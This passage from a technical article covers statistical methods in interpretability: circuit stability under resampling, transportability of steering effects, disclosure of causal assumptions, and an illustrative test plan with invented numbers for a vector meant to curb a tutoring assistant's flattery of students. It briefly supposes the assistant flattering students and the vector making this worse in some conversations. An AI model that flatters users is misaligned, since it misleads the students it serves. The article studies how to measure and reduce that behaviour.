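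Optimised vectors did much better. Ten randomly chosen training examples each produced a vector, and on average 24.6% of captions contained an invented object, with a spread of 2.0 points. However, the share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell from 81.0% to 67.4%. Shi and colleagues then chose an example on which the model's own answers varied greatly in quality. With its vector, a similar share of captions (25.8%) contained an invented object, but the captions still mentioned 77.6% of the real objects. The choice of example therefore had little influence on the rate of invented objects but clearly affected how many real objects the captions left out.

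The vector from the chosen example also helped with a different kind of question, yes/no questions about which objects are in an image. It raised accuracy on these questions by 3.2 to 6.5 percentage points on three image collections.

One example can work here because optimisation, unlike a difference in means, uses the model's gradients. The training also pulled the vector towards a reference computed from the image and an artificial reconstruction of it. The vector's success on other images shows that it isn't specific to its example, but another example might still give a different direction. Measuring the cosine similarity between the ten vectors would test this.

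### Circuits recomputed on resampled data

The choice of prompts affects ablation and patching studies as well. A *circuit* is a small part of a model that accounts for most of its behaviour on a task, usually written as a list of connections between components. To find one, researchers score every connection by patching or with a faster gradient approximation, average the scores over a dataset and keep the connections that score highest.

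Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much circuits change when the data change. They used the *bootstrap* to make 100 new datasets, each the same size as the original, by drawing prompts from it at random, so that some prompts appeared several times in a dataset and others not at all. They compared the resulting circuits by their *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. They also measured *circuit error*, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

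Across three tasks and three small models, the Jaccard index averaged 0.561 and the error averaged 0.440, but these averages combine very different cases.

| Task | Model | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Indirect objects | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
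| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |

A circuit that disagrees with the model on 66% or 80% of prompts is a poor explanation, so its instability is weak evidence about good circuits. The indirect-object result for GPT-2 small is more informative because those circuits reproduce the model's answer on 89% of prompts. Even so, two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.67 differ in about a fifth of their connections.

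Most of this instability probably comes from selecting connections, not from scoring them. In GPT-2 small, exact patching scores for a connection had a standard deviation across prompts of about half their mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean, but even a tiny change in score can add or remove a connection near the cut-off. Gradient approximations add more noise, since their standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

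Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were more stable across freshly generated prompts or paraphrases than across bootstrap samples. On the two tasks that had all three tests, the average index was about 0.43 with the bootstrap, 0.75 with fresh prompts and 0.80 with paraphrases. The researchers suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes of wording. But fresh datasets of the same size should vary about as much as bootstrap samples do. The error of Llama-3.2-1B's indirect-object circuits also fell from 0.66 with the bootstrap to 0.15 with fresh prompts. The tests may therefore have differed in something else, such as the number of prompts, so the results don't establish that wording matters less than sampling.

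When Méloux and colleagues varied the data and several analysis choices together for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, they got 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

The circuit also depended on the size of the perturbation. Another test on GPT-2 small used corrupted prompts made by adding random noise to the token vectors, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2. Using more prompts can't resolve the differences between circuits found at different amplitudes, because a component's effect under a small perturbation is a different quantity from its effect under a large one.

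## How to test a claim about all inputs

Running a prompt with and without a steering vector shows the vector's effect on that prompt. Extending the result to other prompts requires assuming that they resemble the tested ones in whatever the effect depends on. Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to establish cause and effect from data, use *transportability* for the question of when an effect found in one population also holds in another.

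### From tested prompts to other prompts

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They give the example of a vector that makes GPT-4 more honest on one distribution of prompts. The question of transportability is whether the vector also works on other kinds of prompt, in other models or in deployment. They say interpretability researchers have largely not adopted the tools for answering it.

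In the simplest case, a researcher can use the reweighting described earlier, which averages the effects in the tested contexts, weighted by each context's share of the new population. This requires testing every context. It also requires the average effect within each context to be the same in both populations, which is easier to overlook. In the earlier example, the slope was 3 on multiple-choice questions and −1 on open-ended ones. If 30% of the new population is multiple-choice, reweighting predicts an average slope of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (−1) = 0.2. But if the tested open-ended questions were short, and those in the new population are long and have a slope of −2, the true average is −0.5. Splitting the contexts by length would fix the prediction, but a researcher would do this only if they suspected that length mattered.

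Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. One common pattern was generalizing from a single distribution of prompts. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they acknowledge that some researchers may use such verbs only by convention.

If a model is deterministic, a researcher can find out what it would have done on the same prompt under a different intervention by running it both ways. The view that claims of this kind are largely unverifiable is therefore too pessimistic. Verification is a serious problem in medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. For steering, the uncertain step is generalizing from tested prompts to untested ones.

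### Disclosing assumptions

In May 2026, Lin and Liu (2026) proposed a rule for such claims in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An *identification assumption* is a condition that must hold for the data to support the causal conclusion. Economists routinely state theirs, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do five things:

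- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal
- name the strategy that supports it
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
- test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it
- explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Lin and Liu audited ten prominent papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, although six discussed their assumptions in part. One person chose and coded the papers, so this isn't an estimate of how common the omission is. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but this adds little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely mention one.

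The proposal is still reasonable, and it would take steering researchers little work. They control when to add the vector, so they can estimate its average effect on the tested prompts with few assumptions beyond a sensible score. The main assumption is about the range of prompts, and Lin and Liu's lists for activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing don't include it. A steering paper could state it in one sentence, such as "within each language and question format, the average effect is the same in our test set and in real use". Researchers could then test whether it is false using fresh prompts from real use.

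Lin and Liu concede that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate. The requirement to say what would count against each assumption is the best protection, because authors can't meet it with a vague assumption.

### When narrow prompts are enough

A narrow set of prompts can be a deliberate choice. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small variations between prompts for exploration, because they help isolate what each component responds to. To confirm a hypothesis about a circuit, they recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions. If a researcher finds that a vector works on English two-option questions without a system prompt, a claim limited to those prompts is sound.

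A study can also aim to make only a narrow claim. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes describing one case from drawing general conclusions about a population. Only general conclusions require a sample that represents the population. Trott discusses generalizing from one model to others, but the distinction applies equally to prompts.

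A more practical objection is that methods should be judged by whether they work on well-chosen test tasks, not by whether researchers can prove what a direction represents. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it depends on something that also matters outside that task. They are right about untested settings, but someone who wants to use a vector in one known setting can sample prompts from it and measure the effect without knowing what the vector represents.

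### A test for one steering vector

Suppose a company wants to use a steering vector to make a tutoring assistant flatter students less. The design below combines published methods, but the combination is only a proposal, and all the results are invented. The design uses two samples of prompts, one to measure how well the vector works in real use and one to find out what its effect depends on.

The first step is to name the target population, for example "all student messages to this assistant during the school year, with the conversation before them". In the evaluation protocol of the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers also begin with scope, specifying the model, layers, behaviour and criteria for success. The company draws 1,000 messages at random from the target population. It chooses the steering strength on other messages, so that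 a strength that happens to suit these 1,000 can't inflate the result.

The company then runs each message with and without the vector. A grader who doesn't know which answer was steered scores both for frankness from 0 to 10, and the effect is the steered score minus the unsteered one. The company also records whether each answer is correct and coherent, since a vector can reduce flattery by damaging the text.

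| Group, chosen in advance | Messages | Mean effect | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 600 | 2.0 | 2% |
| English, long | 250 | 1.0 | 12% |
| Spanish, short | 120 | 0.8 | 15% |
| Spanish, long | 30 | −0.5 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 1.53 | 8% |

The mean absolute effect is 1.62 and the standard deviation is 1.13. Both measures come from the elementary-effects method, and the share of reversed inputs comes from Tan and colleagues' work on steering. A report that gave only the mean of 1.53 would not show that the vector makes the assistant more flattering in most long Spanish conversations.

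The lowest of many noisy group averages is low partly by chance. If 20 groups of 30 messages all had a true mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1, the lowest group average would still be about 1.1. The company should therefore choose the groups before looking at the results and retest the worst one on new messages.

Two of the measures that Barez and colleagues suggest are useful here, but both ignore the direction of the effect. *Behavioural coverage* is the share of inputs on which the absolute effect exceeds some threshold. A vector that made every answer more flattering could score 100%, so for steering it is better to count only effects in the intended direction. *Paraphrase consistency* compares the effect across rewordings of the same input:

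1 − (variance of the effect across paraphrases) / (mean squared effect across paraphrases).

Consistency is the ratio μ² / (μ² + σ²) from earlier sections, calculated over each input's paraphrases and then averaged over inputs. An effect of −2 on every paraphrase gives a consistency of 1, as does an effect of +2, so the signed effects are still needed.

### Comparison with random vectors and prompting

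To check that the result depends on this particular direction, the company adds 19 random vectors of the same length, one at a time, on 100 of the messages. It calculates the same measures for each vector and compares them with the steering vector's results on those messages. The random vectors' mean absolute effect also gives a baseline for noise. If it were 0.8, for example, many of the small reversals in the table could be noise. A vector from shuffled training examples would be a stricter control, as explained earlier.

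The company should also compare steering with an instruction not to flatter the student, using all 1,000 messages. Barez and colleagues' protocol includes random directions, principal components, single neurons and probes as possible baselines. Prompting is a more important comparison for choosing a method because it takes little effort and often works as well as steering. Comparing the two message by message is more informative than comparing averages, because it could show that the instruction works on the long Spanish conversations where the vector fails. The company could then use the instruction for those conversations.

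### Finding what the effect depends on

The first sample can show that the vector fails on long Spanish conversations, but not always why. If most of those conversations are about essays, the cause may be the subject rather than the length or language. The second sample therefore varies six factors independently.

| Factor | Example settings | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Question, with its topic | 1,000 questions in ten subjects | Draw another question |
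| Format | Two options, yes or no, free text | Rewrite the question |
| Language | English, Spanish | Translate the conversation |
| Length | 50, 500 or 5,000 words | Add earlier conversation |
| System prompt | None, encouraging, strict | Replace the instructions |
| Strength | 0.5 to 1.5 | Rescale the vector |

Topic has to be treated as part of the question rather than varied separately, because a researcher can translate a question about fractions but can't turn it into the same question about history. The analysis should use the effect of steering on the frankness score rather than the score itself, because differences across inputs in how flattering the unsteered model is would otherwise add to the variance.

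Each row of the design is a random combination of the six settings. For the first-order and total indices, the researcher draws two tables of N rows and makes one further table per factor by swapping a column, as described earlier. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) give the cost of this scheme for k factors in *sensobol*, their guide to a software package for such analyses:

number of runs = N × (k + 2).

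With 1,000 rows and six factors, this takes 1,000 × (6 + 2) = 8,000 steered runs. Each prompt also needs an unsteered run, because the output is the difference between the two. One of the eight tables changes only the strength, so it has the same prompts as another table and can reuse its unsteered runs. The other seven tables need 7,000 unsteered runs in total.

| Part of the test | Runs |
|---|---|
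| 1,000 real messages, with and without the vector | 2,000 |
| The same messages with an instruction instead | 1,000 |
| 19 random vectors on 100 messages | 1,900 |
| Second sample, steered | 8,000 |
| Second sample, unsteered | 7,000 |
| Total | 19,900 |

The 20,000 runs are a modest number compared with Fan and colleagues' 1.42 million steered answers. The count assumes the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the model samples its answers at random, the researcher should average several runs for each combination, as *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* does for its random infection model. Five runs per combination would bring the total to about 100,000.

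A thousand rows are enough to find the most important factors but not to rule out the minor ones. Puy and colleagues tested a standard eight-factor function with 10,240 runs, or 1,024 rows. The largest first-order index was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.85. They also estimated the index of a *dummy* factor, which has no influence on the output, to see how large an index estimation error alone could produce. One real factor had a total index of 0.035, which they couldn't distinguish from this error. Halving the width of the intervals takes about four times as many rows, or 32,000 steered runs for the tutoring assistant.

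The researcher may also want to know which pairs of factors interact. According to *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022), adding the indices for pairs raises the number of steered runs to N × (2k + 2), which is 14,000 here. The extra runs can be worthwhile. In a population growth model that Puy and colleagues analysed, the separate effects of the three factors explained only 26% of the variance, while the interaction between the growth rate and the initial population explained 67%.

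A group can have a reversed effect even if the features that define it, here length and language, hardly interact. In the first table, the mean effect is 2.0 on short English conversations, 1.0 lower on long English ones, and 1.2 lower on short Spanish ones. If the two reductions added up, the effect on long Spanish conversations would be 2.0 − 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. The measured effect of −0.5 isn't much lower. The two reductions would then account for most of the reversal, and the researcher could have predicted that part from the other three groups.

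Sensitivity indices should come after the plain summary of the effects. Saltelli and colleagues point out that the meaning of a factor's share of the variance depends on how large the variance is. If the effect ranged only from 1.9 to 2.1, a factor that explained 80% of its variance would hardly matter.

### Bounding rare failures

Suppose the company defines a *serious failure* as a fall of at least 3 points in frankness, and finds none in 300 independent messages. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

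0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If a test of 300 messages produces no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after n messages without a failure is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 messages without a failure. A single failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A limit of 1% may not be reassuring, because it allows up to 10,000 serious failures in a million conversations. If the worst failures occur in a rare group, such as messages from students in distress, the company should draw a separate sample from that group, because a random sample of 300 might include only two or three such messages.

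The calculation also assumes that the messages are independent. If the 300 were 30 questions with ten paraphrases each, and paraphrases always succeeded or failed together, they would provide only 30 independent results, and the upper limit would be 9.5%. The 8,000 steered runs in the second sample aren't 8,000 independent tests either, because most share five of their six settings with another run. Their mix of settings is also artificial, so even the independent runs can't bound the failure rate in real use.

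The bound applies only to the population the company sampled, and messages from September may differ from those in exam season. If students try to get flattery on purpose, they will search for messages on which the vector fails, so a low failure rate on random messages is weak evidence of how often they will succeed.

### Missing inputs and linked factors

No estimator can make up for an omitted factor. Saltelli and colleagues warn that an analysis doesn't explore uncertainty in anything outside its chosen factors. If the vector fails whenever a student attaches a photograph, but the second sample contains only text, the researcher could estimate every index accurately and still miss the failure. The first sample offers some protection, because real messages vary in ways the researcher didn't list. Reading the conversations with the most negative effects may suggest a missing factor, which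 the researcher can then vary deliberately.

The factors are independent in the second sample but dependent in real use. Independent sampling also produces some combinations that students would never write, such as a yes-or-no question about fractions at the end of a 5,000-word essay on Shakespeare. A large index may come mostly from these combinations. Removing them makes the sample more realistic, but it makes the factors dependent again, which brings back the problem of dividing the variance among them.

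Some factors can't be varied separately. For example, if every natural request for feedback on a poem needs a free-text answer, treating the topic and format of those requests as one factor is more accurate than treating them as two.
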